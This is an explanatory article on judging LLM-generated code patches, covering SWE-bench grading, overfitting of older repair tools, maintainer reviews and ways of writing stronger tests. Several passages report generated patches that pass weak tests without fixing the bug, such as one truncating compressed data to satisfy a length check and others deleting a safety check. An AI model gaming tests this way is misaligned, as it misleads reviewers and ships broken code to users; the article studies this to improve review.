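# Reviewing and selecting code patches written by language models before deployment

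## What a generated patch is and what makes it valid

A patch is a proposed change to a program's code, stored as a list of lines to remove and lines to add. Programmers have shared patches for decades, usually to fix bugs or close security holes, and language models now write them in large numbers too. Given a fault report and the program's code, a model produces a candidate fix. A person or an automated system must then decide whether to include that fix in the released program. The most common evidence that a patch is correct is that the program's tests pass with it applied. But tests cover only a small sample of the inputs a program will receive, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong.

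### From a bug report to a patch

A generated patch starts from an issue, which is a written report of a fault (or a request) on a project's tracker, and the repository that holds the project's code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such issues from 12 popular Python projects into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the repository has about 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own fix edits about 33 lines.

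The author model, the language model that writes the patch, first has to find the code that needs to change. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies and divides the work into five jobs: preparing the repository for search, locating the faulty code, writing the repair, checking the candidates, and selecting one. A scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model, fetches files and runs commands for it. Some designers fix the order of the steps in advance. Others build agents, in which the model reads the result of each command before it picks the next. An agent can edit the code, run tests, and revise the code after a failure many times before it submits a patch.

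These systems have improved very fast. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of their tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 resolved 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder set.

Review begins inside such a system, where the checking and selecting steps discard candidates. After the system hands over its patch, the project's automatic tests run, an analysis tool or a second model may examine the change, and a maintainer reads it before it reaches users. Each of these is a reviewer in the broad sense of anything that accepts or rejects a patch. At this point nobody has the developers' own fix to compare with. Often there is also no test that triggers the bug, and Jiang and colleagues list this as one difference from older research on automatic repair.

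### A patch that passes its test and is wrong

Take an invented case. A web shop lists its goods ten to a page, and a customer complains that the last few never show up: with 25 items the shop makes 2 pages, where it needs 3. The function responsible divides and drops the remainder (`//` is Python's division with rounding down). An author model proposes this change:

```diff
 def page_count(items, per_page):
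-    return items // per_page
+    return items // per_page + 1
```

The project has one test for the function, which checks that 25 items give 3 pages. The test failed before the patch and passes now. The patch corrects the count whenever the last page is only partly full, but it adds an empty page whenever the items fill every page exactly. A shop with 20 items, which used to get the correct 2 pages, now gets 3.

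This patch is *plausible*, which means only that it passes a stated set of tests. It is not *valid*, because a valid patch fixes the problem as intended and breaks nothing else. Plausibility depends on the tests, so this patch would no longer be plausible if they included a check that 20 items give 2 pages.

The 25-item check is a *reproduction test*, which fails on the buggy program and should pass once the bug is gone. The 20-item check is a *regression test*, which checks that behaviour that was already right hasn't changed. A project needs both, since the reproduction test doesn't detect the new damage and the regression test passes on the buggy code.

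Suppose the developers later settle on `(items + per_page - 1) // per_page`. The fix they adopt is called the *reference patch*, and it exists only once they have fixed the bug. Rounding the quotient up with a library function would be equally good, so a patch need not match the reference to be valid. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers judged 177 patches correct. Of these, 45 differed in their code from the developers' versions, and some changed a different part of the program.

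The source that supplies the correct output for a test is called the *test oracle*. For 25 items, we know the correct output from the customer's complaint, but the complaint doesn't cover an empty shop. The old code returns 0 pages in that case, while a designer might well want 1, with a note that there is nothing for sale. Wu and colleagues list several possible oracles, including an existing assertion in the test suite, a new test based on the requirement, a reference implementation and a human reviewer's judgment. Testing more inputs does not help if the oracle supplies the wrong outputs for them.

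A reviewer makes a *false acceptance* when it accepts an invalid patch, as the shop's single test did, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a valid one.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of what researchers know about generated patches comes from SWE-bench. Each of its tasks comes from a pull request, a bundle of code changes, that a project accepted. Jimenez and colleagues separated the changes to test files from the remaining changes, which serve as the reference patch. They ran the changed test files before and after applying the reference patch and kept two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the patch and pass after it, so they act as reproduction tests. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and act as regression tests. The median task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. To grade a model's patch, the benchmark software restores the repository to its state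 before the fix, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the same test files. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. The model works from the issue and the old code and never sees these tests.

Later work often uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks graded in the same way. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

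Tests can accept an incorrect patch or reject a correct one. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that the benchmark runs only the test files changed in the original pull request, so a patch may break something covered by the project's other test files. They also describe a false acceptance in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, trying to create the point (1, 2) produced an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. A generated patch skipped the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and the tests passed, but it also allowed points with coordinates that really are imaginary. The reference patch fixed the check itself.

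One example of false rejection comes from Pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that doesn't define it fails before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks but evidently missed this one. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. These tasks were the most likely to be faulty, so the figure does not apply to all 500 Verified tasks.

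OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too. If the same share of the tasks behind the 80.3% score is broken, the systems must have passed some broken tasks, and those passes are poor evidence about the patches.

### The older repair tools

Researchers built programs that repair other programs well before language models could do it, and they were the first to encounter the problem with tests. GenProg, a much-studied example, takes a C program with a failing test and makes random variants by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program. It keeps and recombines the variants that pass more tests until one passes them all. RSRepair uses random search instead of this evolutionary process, and AE makes no random choices. Their published results looked impressive.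 GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs, AE repaired 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair repaired all 24 that its developers tried.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reapplied the archived patches and compared the patched programs' output with the correct output.

| Tool | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible, and equivalent to a single deletion | Correct |
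|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Of 588 patches, 407 failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and faults in the test setup had hidden the failures. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code and did not check the image. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg's setup ran it on the newly patched PHP interpreter, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could be recorded as a success. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches actually passed the tests.

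Most of the patches that passed had removed functionality. (The deletion column includes patches that insert an early return or exit, which has the same effect.) Qi and colleagues explain that this happens when only one test uses a feature and that test exposes a bug in it, so removing the feature also removes the failure. In libtiff, the bug was a faulty check against integer overflow. The generated patches deleted the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code on the machine.

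To see how much the elaborate searches contributed, the team wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, matching or beating each of the three tools on both counts.

The team itself judged which patches were correct. For every plausible patch it called wrong, it also supplied a test that the patch fails, which makes those verdicts easy to check.

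They then repaired the test scripts, added those new tests and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong. It produced 13 more patches, all invalid. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests stopped the bad patches but did not lead to good ones, probably because GenProg's possible edits included few correct fixes. This failure to find correct patches is unlikely to carry over to language models, which can write new code and read the issue. Weak tests do still let through invalid patches from language models, as the SymPy patch shows.

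*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, used a cleaner design the same year. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from a first-year programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers built the other, mostly with an automatic tool, to reach every branch of a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to generate patches. The researchers withheld the second suite until each patch was finished, which makes its tests *held-out tests*.

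Every patch necessarily passed all the tests used to generate it. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. When the buggy program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to lower its held-out score than to raise it. Smith and colleagues use a machine learning term and say the patches *overfit*, meaning they fit the tests but don't meet the requirement behind them.

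One of their examples shows how small the gap can be. A student's function for the median of three numbers failed on the inputs 2, 0 and 1. This time GenProg used the automatically generated test suite, and one of its patches returned the third number in many cases where the second was smaller than the first. The patch passed all six tests because only one of them has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. For the inputs 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8, while the student's original correctly returned 6.

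These programs are tiny and the tools are old, so the 75% is not a good estimate for anything current. But the same study found that the students' own fixes also overfit, with no significant difference from the tools, which makes it hard to blame the search methods alone. Anyone who can see which tests fail and works until they pass runs the same risk of overfitting.

### How far to trust an accepted patch

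Two standard measures describe a reviewer's results. *Recall* is the share of valid patches that the reviewer accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted patches that are valid. Users of the released program depend on precision, but the reviewer does not fully control it because it also depends on the quality of the incoming patches.

Let p be the share of incoming patches that are valid. Let r be the share of valid patches that the reviewer accepts (its recall) and f the share of invalid patches that it accepts. Valid and accepted patches then make up pr of the total, and invalid but accepted ones make up (1 − p)f. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

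**probability that an accepted patch is valid = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)**

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of valid patches and 30% of invalid ones, and 100 patches come in.

| | 40 of 100 valid | 10 of 100 valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Invalid patches accepted | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0.3 × 90 = 27 |
| All accepted | 54 | 36 |
| Precision | 36/54 = 67% | 9/36 = 25% |

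The reviewer is the same in both columns, but two-thirds of accepted patches are valid with the better author and only a quarter with the worse one. This is because review multiplies the odds that a patch is valid by r/f, which is 3 in this example. Odds of 40 to 60 become 2 to 1 for the better author, and odds of 10 to 90 become 1 to 3 for the worse one.

Accepting fewer invalid patches therefore usually raises precision more than rejecting fewer valid ones. In the 10-valid case, raising recall to 1.0 would increase precision only from 25% to 27%, while lowering f from 0.3 to 0.1 would increase it to 50%.

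If a reviewer reruns tests that the author has already used to pick its patch, every candidate passes, valid or not. In the formula, r and f are then both 1, and precision stays at p. For the three tools of 2015, 12 of 181 plausible patches were valid, so p was under 7%. The reviewer in the table would have raised precision to about 18%. Today's author models start with a much higher p, since most of their test-passing patches are valid on Wang and colleagues' estimates, so the same reviewer would reach a higher precision on their patches.

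That last step assumes that r and f stay the same when the patches change, but they may not. A reviewer that easily spots a deleted safety check can miss an extra page in a web shop. An f measured on GenProg's crude deletions would be a poor estimate of f for a modern model's mistakes.

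## Finding out what the existing tests prove

The first check on a generated patch is usually the project's existing tests. To learn how many invalid patches pass them, researchers need a more reliable way to judge the patches. Some have asked the projects' maintainers to judge them, and others have written more tests.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one maintains Sphinx (which builds documentation), and one maintains pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest released in mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and either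 accepted each patch or requested changes, but no accepted patch entered the projects.

METR mixed in 47 reference patches that human developers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told who wrote each patch, and they accepted only 68% of these 47. METR treats the rejections as noise in the review and divides every score by 0.68, so a model whose patches are accepted on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's tests (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

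The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn away good AI patches as often as good human ones. But they may have recognised some of the human fixes, since that code is already in their projects. If so, 68% is too high a baseline and the real gap is smaller. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect with a patch, and this favoured the models. The gap also varies a lot between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so its larger gap could come from the project or the reviewer.

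Maintainers may reject a valid patch. METR asked them for the main reason for each rejection. Some rejected patches were invalid because they didn't fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code. Others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so only part of the 24.2-point gap comes from tests accepting invalid patches. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as the only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

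But most of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. METR also asked the maintainers to estimate, as a percentage, how close each patch was to something they would merge. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a pass, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a patch that works but fails review. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and their benchmark uses acceptance criteria written by maintainers. One task in a C++ project asks for a helper function that prints every warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so no test of the program's current behaviour could detect the difference. The patch fails the criteria because, if someone later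 changes where the helper sends its text, these warnings would be split between two places.

METR acknowledges several limits to its study. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on each proposed change). The study covers only one benchmark and one agent setup. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly over time than the test scores, but this result is weak and depends on the choice of models.

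### Adding tests to catch invalid patches

Maintainers' time is scarce, so most studies of this question add tests instead. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems and used GPT-5 to write stricter tests in two stages. All the patches had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests.

The first stage deals with code that the tests never run. The model gets the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes a first batch of new tests. An analysis program then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. A coverage tool records which of these lines the tests run, and the model writes tests for the rest.

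A test can run a line of code without checking its result, so the second stage looks for errors missed this way. The model writes variants of the reference patch, called mutants, that are meant to be wrong but pass the original tests. Three model votes then decide whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the enlarged test suite, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

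The final tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, about 20%, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first batch of tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Filling the coverage gaps raised that only to 198, and adding the wrong variants raised it to 251.

One task required the web framework Django to pass a database password to a PostgreSQL program through an environment variable. Python accepts only text there, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five generated patches left out the conversion. They all passed the original test, which used the password `secret`, but failed a new test that used a number. According to the paper's summary, the issue was about using the environment variable and didn't mention numeric passwords, so a maintainer could dispute whether these patches are invalid.

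Other cases are less open to dispute. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that creates a copy of a record. The button was shown to users who had permission to change records, and the issue asked for it to depend on permission to add them instead. One patch required both permissions. The original tests didn't include a user who could add records but not change them.

Two of the researchers on the ICML paper by Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. Of these, 46 had fundamentally wrong logic, 29 were incomplete fixes, and the rest mishandled data types or edge cases. All of these errors affect how the code behaves, unlike many of the problems METR's maintainers complained about.

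The number of bad patches found this way depends heavily on the search. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tool by the same lead author, which used GPT-4o to write extra tests but did not look for wrong variants. Its tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A patch may pass extra tests only because those tests are weak.

No group seems to have repeated METR's maintainer review with 2026 models. The closest later check is *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which audited 4,487 passing patches by models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. An agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes and the generated patch fails. A second agent compares each remaining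 test with the task description and discards it if it checks something that nobody requested. The audit classified 1,545 of the patches (34.4%) as invalid.

One of the tasks added stepped slices to a programming language, so that `a[::-1] = a` should reverse the array `a`. A generated patch copied the elements one by one within the same array and overwrote values it had not yet copied, so [1, 2, 3] became [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. The benchmark's tests missed this because they only copied from a separate array.

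Models wrote and judged these tests, so some of the 1,545 verdicts probably rest on a misreading of the task. If we assume that both studies' verdicts are correct and that the original tests reject no valid patches, we can estimate f, the share of invalid patches that the original tests accept.

| | Yu, Cao and colleagues, leading system | Yao and colleagues, all systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the original tests | 78.8% | 50.6% |
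| Also pass the added tests (valid) | 62.2% | 33.2% |
| Invalid | 37.8% | 66.8% |
| Invalid but accepted by the original tests | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| f | 16.6/37.8 = 44% | 17.4/66.8 = 26% |
| Precision | 62.2/78.8 = 79% | 33.2/50.6 = 66% |

The original tests in the right-hand column reject a larger share of the invalid patches, but precision is lower because fewer of the patches were valid to begin with.

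### Tests that are too strict

Tests can reject valid patches, and adding tests can make the problem worse. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to incidental choices in the reference patch. The automatic step for loosening tests had missed these.

In one case, pytest crashed while displaying certain binary values. The reference patch fixed the crash and also limited the displayed text to 42 characters, a number the issue does not call for. A generated test enforced that limit, so it would have rejected a patch that fixed the crash but displayed more text.

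The researchers revised or removed these tests before they counted the 2,184 rejections. Of the 500 tasks, 53 (10.6%) had a faulty test. The researchers describe this as the rate of wrongly rejecting good patches, but Wu and colleagues point out that the share of tasks with a faulty test is different from the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Nobody has measured the share of valid patches rejected here. Without the 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches drops to 1,683, or 15% of the total. The other 501 rejections depend on how well the researchers repaired the tests.

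*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that guards against this. A new test must pass on the original code and the reference patch, and it must fail on the wrong patch that prompted it. It must also pass on every other passing patch for the task that isn't known to be wrong. The last condition removes tests that accept only the reference patch's approach, but it requires other acceptable patches to check against. The study left 81 tasks with known bad patches unchanged, mostly because every passing patch other than the reference patch was wrong.

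Developers' own tests can also be too strict, because developers write them to check one particular change. In OpenAI's audit of 138 often-failed Verified tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforce implementation details, like the function name that the Pylint task's description doesn't mention. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one change to SymPy fixed three problems in the same function. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three.

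A model can pass such tests if it has seen the reference patch, or text about it, during training. In one Django task, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning mentions that the parameter may have been introduced around Django 4.1. This pass is evidence that the model had learned about later versions of Django, so a reviewer should not count it as evidence of bug-fixing skill.

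OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found faults of both kinds. An automatic filter examined the 731 tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Some task descriptions omitted a requirement that the tests enforce, and some pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

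Weak tests were the most common fault the engineers found, in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for the agents. Even 9.4% is probably too low, because the engineers saw only the flagged tasks, and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal tests that reject correct patches than tests that accept wrong ones. When Yu, Cao and colleagues added tests to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, at least one previously passing patch failed in 97 of them (65%). The true figure may well lie between 9.4% and 65%, because one failing patch is an easier standard to meet than an engineer's judgment that the task is broken, and they sampled only tasks that some system had passed.

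### Errors in reading the test results

A verdict can also be wrong because the software misreads the results. SWE-bench works out which tests passed by searching the text log of each run, using a short parser written for each project. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that these parsers often fail. Django's log usually gives a test's name and result on one line, but if the test has a description, the entry takes up two:

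```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The parser treated "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. It stores each result under the test's name, so if two tests had the same description, the later result would replace the earlier one. If the parser misses a test when the benchmark's designers list the tests a patch must pass, the list won't include that test, and a patch can break it without affecting the score.

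Correcting the parser changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. It also showed that 79 patches recorded as passing on Verified should have failed, along with 64 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset that overlaps with Verified. The researchers made these corrections before adding any new tests.

### Checking a test suite before relying on it

The reviewer of a new patch has no reference patch, so they can't simply run SWE-ABS on it. They can still check four things with only the bug report, the code and the tests. The example here is the web shop's faulty page counter.

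The reviewer should first confirm that the tests ran. This means running them on the old code and then on the patched code, and keeping the full log with the name and result of every test. The same tests should appear in both runs, and a skipped or missing test should not count as a pass. The reproduction test should fail on the old code because of the reported bug, not because of a missing import. The reviewer should also check that the patch has not altered the tests or the scripts that run them. Running the project's whole test suite is worthwhile if time allows. In the PatchDiff study of SWE-bench Verified, which Wu and colleagues summarise, 68 of 877 plausible patches proved wrong when the researchers ran all the available developer tests.

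A coverage tool can then show whether the tests run the changed lines and the code that depends on them. If no test runs a changed line, the passing result is no evidence about that line. Even full coverage doesn't prove that a patch is correct. The shop's single test runs every line of the page-counting function, and the faulty patch still passes.

The third check is to read what the tests assert and try to write a wrong program that passes them. If we replace the body of the shop's function with `return 3`, the test with 25 items still passes, so it places almost no limit on what the function does. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, each task's writer acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution.

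Models sometimes find such gaps on their own. Yao and colleagues describe a task whose tests check only the length of some compressed data, comparing it with that of an earlier version. One generated patch shortened the data by cutting off its end, which left a file that no program could decompress. A test that decompressed the data and checked its contents would have caught this.

The last step is to check whether the bug report, the documentation or the program's established behaviour supports each assertion. Exact error messages, function names and the order of results need particular attention, because two good fixes can easily differ on them. It also helps to look for a reasonable fix that the assertion would reject. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* gives this job to models from two different families and clears a task without further checks only if neither model finds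 such an assertion. In the web shop, a test that expects 1 page when there are no items would be unsupported. The shop's owner has to decide what should happen in that case, and until then a reviewer should not reject a patch for failing that test.

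## Writing tests that do not depend on the patch

When the existing tests don't check for the reported bug, new ones are needed. A language model now often writes them, and it may be the same model that is writing the patch. Such a test is good evidence only if its expected result comes from somewhere other than the patch.

### How a test can agree with a wrong patch

Suppose a customer of the web shop types `l0` into the quantity box, with a small letter L in place of the digit 1. The shop accepts the order and charges for one item. The customer reports this and asks for an error message when the box contains anything but a number. The function that reads the box tries to convert the text to a whole number and returns 1 if that fails. An author model changes the 1 to a 0:

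```diff
 def read_quantity(text):
     try:
         return int(text)
     except ValueError:
-        return 1
+        return 0
```

With this patch, the customer no longer pays for an unwanted item but still sees no error. A model that has read the patch wrote the first test below, and someone who has read only the customer's report wrote the second.

```python
def test_written_after_the_patch():
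    assert read_quantity("l0") == 0

def test_written_from_the_report():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        read_quantity("l0")
```

The second test passes only if the function raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unsuitable value.

| | Buggy program (returns 1) | Patch (returns 0) | Valid fix (raises an error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written after the patch | fails | passes | fails |
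| Test written from the report | fails | fails | passes |

The first test fails before the patch and passes after it, as a reproduction test should, but the patch is wrong and the test would fail on a valid fix. If someone adds the test to the project's suite, whoever later fixes the function correctly will see it fail and have to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens when a model has only the code to work from (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026). They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and injected small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, given the old code and the faulty new code. It could revise each test up to six times until the test passed.

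Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the others gave the same result on the faulty and the correct code. In one SciPy case, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

Charoosaei and colleagues also replayed the later history of each project, up to 49 pull requests, and found that 83% to 91% of the tests that asserted a fault still asserted it at the end. The model had no bug report and was told to aim for passing tests, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a model that has a report to read. But ordinary test generators also discard any test that fails on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that exposed a fault.

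### Write down the expected behaviour first

The order of work can prevent this. Before anyone looks at a patch, the test writer (a person or a model) reads the bug report, the documentation and the old code, and lists what the program should do. For the quantity box, the list might look like this:

| Customer types | The shop should | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `l0` | show an error and take no order | bug report |
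| `3` | take an order for 3 items | existing behaviour |
| nothing | show an error | bug report, on a natural reading |
| `-2` | undecided | none |

The current function accepts negative numbers and the customer's report doesn't cover them, so the last row can't become a test yet.

The list also shows a flaw in the test written from the report. The customer asked for an error message and never mentioned a `ValueError`. A developer could leave `read_quantity` unchanged and have the order form reject the text before calling it, and this valid fix would fail the test. A better test submits the form with `l0` in the box and checks that the shop shows an error and takes no order.

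*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (2026) describes ORION, a tool that works from such a list. A model writes tests from the listed behaviours rather than directly from the code change. Each test references the entry it checks, so the software can find entries without tests and request more tests. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) mentions AugmenTest, a tool that takes expected results from documentation and developers' comments without access to the code.

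*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) includes a small experiment on whether seeing a patch helps GPT-4 write tests. Given only the issue and some files retrieved by a search, the model wrote a successful reproduction test for 8.1% of 172 issues. The rate was 10.5% when it had the reference patch and the files it changes, and the same when it had a wrong patch and its files. Telling the model which existing test file to extend helped more, raising the rate to 15.1% without a patch. So a reviewer can point the test writer to the right test file and still withhold the change. The experiment doesn't show that reading a wrong patch is harmless, because it did not count how many wrong patches the resulting tests accept.

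Choosing the inputs is separate from deciding the expected results, and models seem better at the first. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that need repair because a new version of Python, Node.js or SQLite behaves differently. For each task, they assembled every possible repair from a menu of code fragments. When they checked these repairs on ordinary inputs, 41.0% of the wrong ones passed. They then gave GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, the release note, the requirement and an example input, but neither the old program nor any repair. It wrote up to three more inputs per task. With these added, 7.0% of the wrong repairs passed, and the check rejected no additional valid ones.

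The expected results in that study came from running the old program on the old version. The model only had to mark inputs for which the old result should no longer apply. It marked 35 of 176, and these were disproportionately inputs that revealed the change. When Chen and colleagues dropped the marked inputs, the check accepted 15.7% of the wrong repairs. For a bug fix, the old program cannot supply the expected results for the most important inputs, those that trigger the bug, because it handles them incorrectly. The test writer has to get those results from the bug report, and a list written before the patch will still be wrong if the writer misunderstands the report.

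### Keep the tests that fail for the reported reason

The next step is to run the new tests on the buggy program and drop any reproduction test that passes there. This catches tests that leave out a condition needed to trigger the bug, which is a common mistake. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models write extra tests for bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults. Of the 185 errors they examined in the generated tests, 46 were of this kind.

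For the quantity box, the failure message should show that the shop accepted the order. A test that fails because of a misspelled function name will probably fail on every patch, valid or not.

Tests that a model writes from an issue often seem to fail for some reason other than the bug, judging by results from Mündler and colleagues. Their benchmark adapts SWE-bench so that the model writes tests instead of a patch. The tests succeed if at least one of them fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, and none fails with that patch. The best agent they tried, running on GPT-4, wrote at least one failing test for 46.4% of the 276 issues, but a failing test passed with the reference patch for only 19.2% of the 276 issues. LIBRO, an older method they tested, tries to reduce this problem by writing several tests and choosing the one whose error most resembles the bug report.

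Systems that write tests have improved since. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that e-Otter++, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced a test that fails before the reference patch and passes after it for 63.0% of the 449 tasks in TDD-Bench Verified, which come from SWE-bench Verified.

A real bug has no reference patch, so the reviewer can confirm that a test fails on the buggy program but not that it passes on a fixed one. A test can also fail on the buggy program and still expect the wrong result. The test that asserts 0 does this, and its failure message describes the quantity clearly.

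For regression tests, the old program is a reasonable source of expected results as long as the bug report doesn't dispute them. Wu and colleagues describe a repair tool, UnsatGuided, that added generated tests to its existing ones. Damage to existing behaviour decreased in 16 of 19 cases. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two. Wu and colleagues note that assertions copied from a buggy program can preserve the bug.

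### Run the tests on each candidate

The remaining tests can now filter patches. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent, a coding agent, write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if it passed every generated test. Precision more than doubled, to 47.8%, but recall was only 20%.

The agent resolved 50 of 276 tasks in the same paper, or about 18%. Given 100 such patches, the filter would accept about four of the 18 valid ones and about four of the 82 invalid ones. This raises the share of valid patches from 18% to about half, but the user loses about 14 valid fixes. Many of these losses probably come from bad tests, since the agent wrote a successful set of tests for only about 16% of the issues. *Otter* (2025), which introduced an earlier system related to e-Otter++, reports a similar trade-off between precision and recall on patches from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

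Mündler and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. The largest recent study of generated tests is *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses a collection of 82,579 patches by many different models for 619 tasks. Based on the benchmarks' official tests, 27,749 of the patches are correct and 54,830 are incorrect. A coding agent writes tests for each task, and the benchmark software runs them on the buggy program, the reference patch and every patch in the collection.

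GPT-5.6-sol, working in OpenAI's Codex agent, wrote tests that failed on the buggy program and passed with the reference patch for 367 tasks (59.29%). The tests for only 57 of those tasks (9.21% of all tasks) also gave the right verdict on every collected patch.

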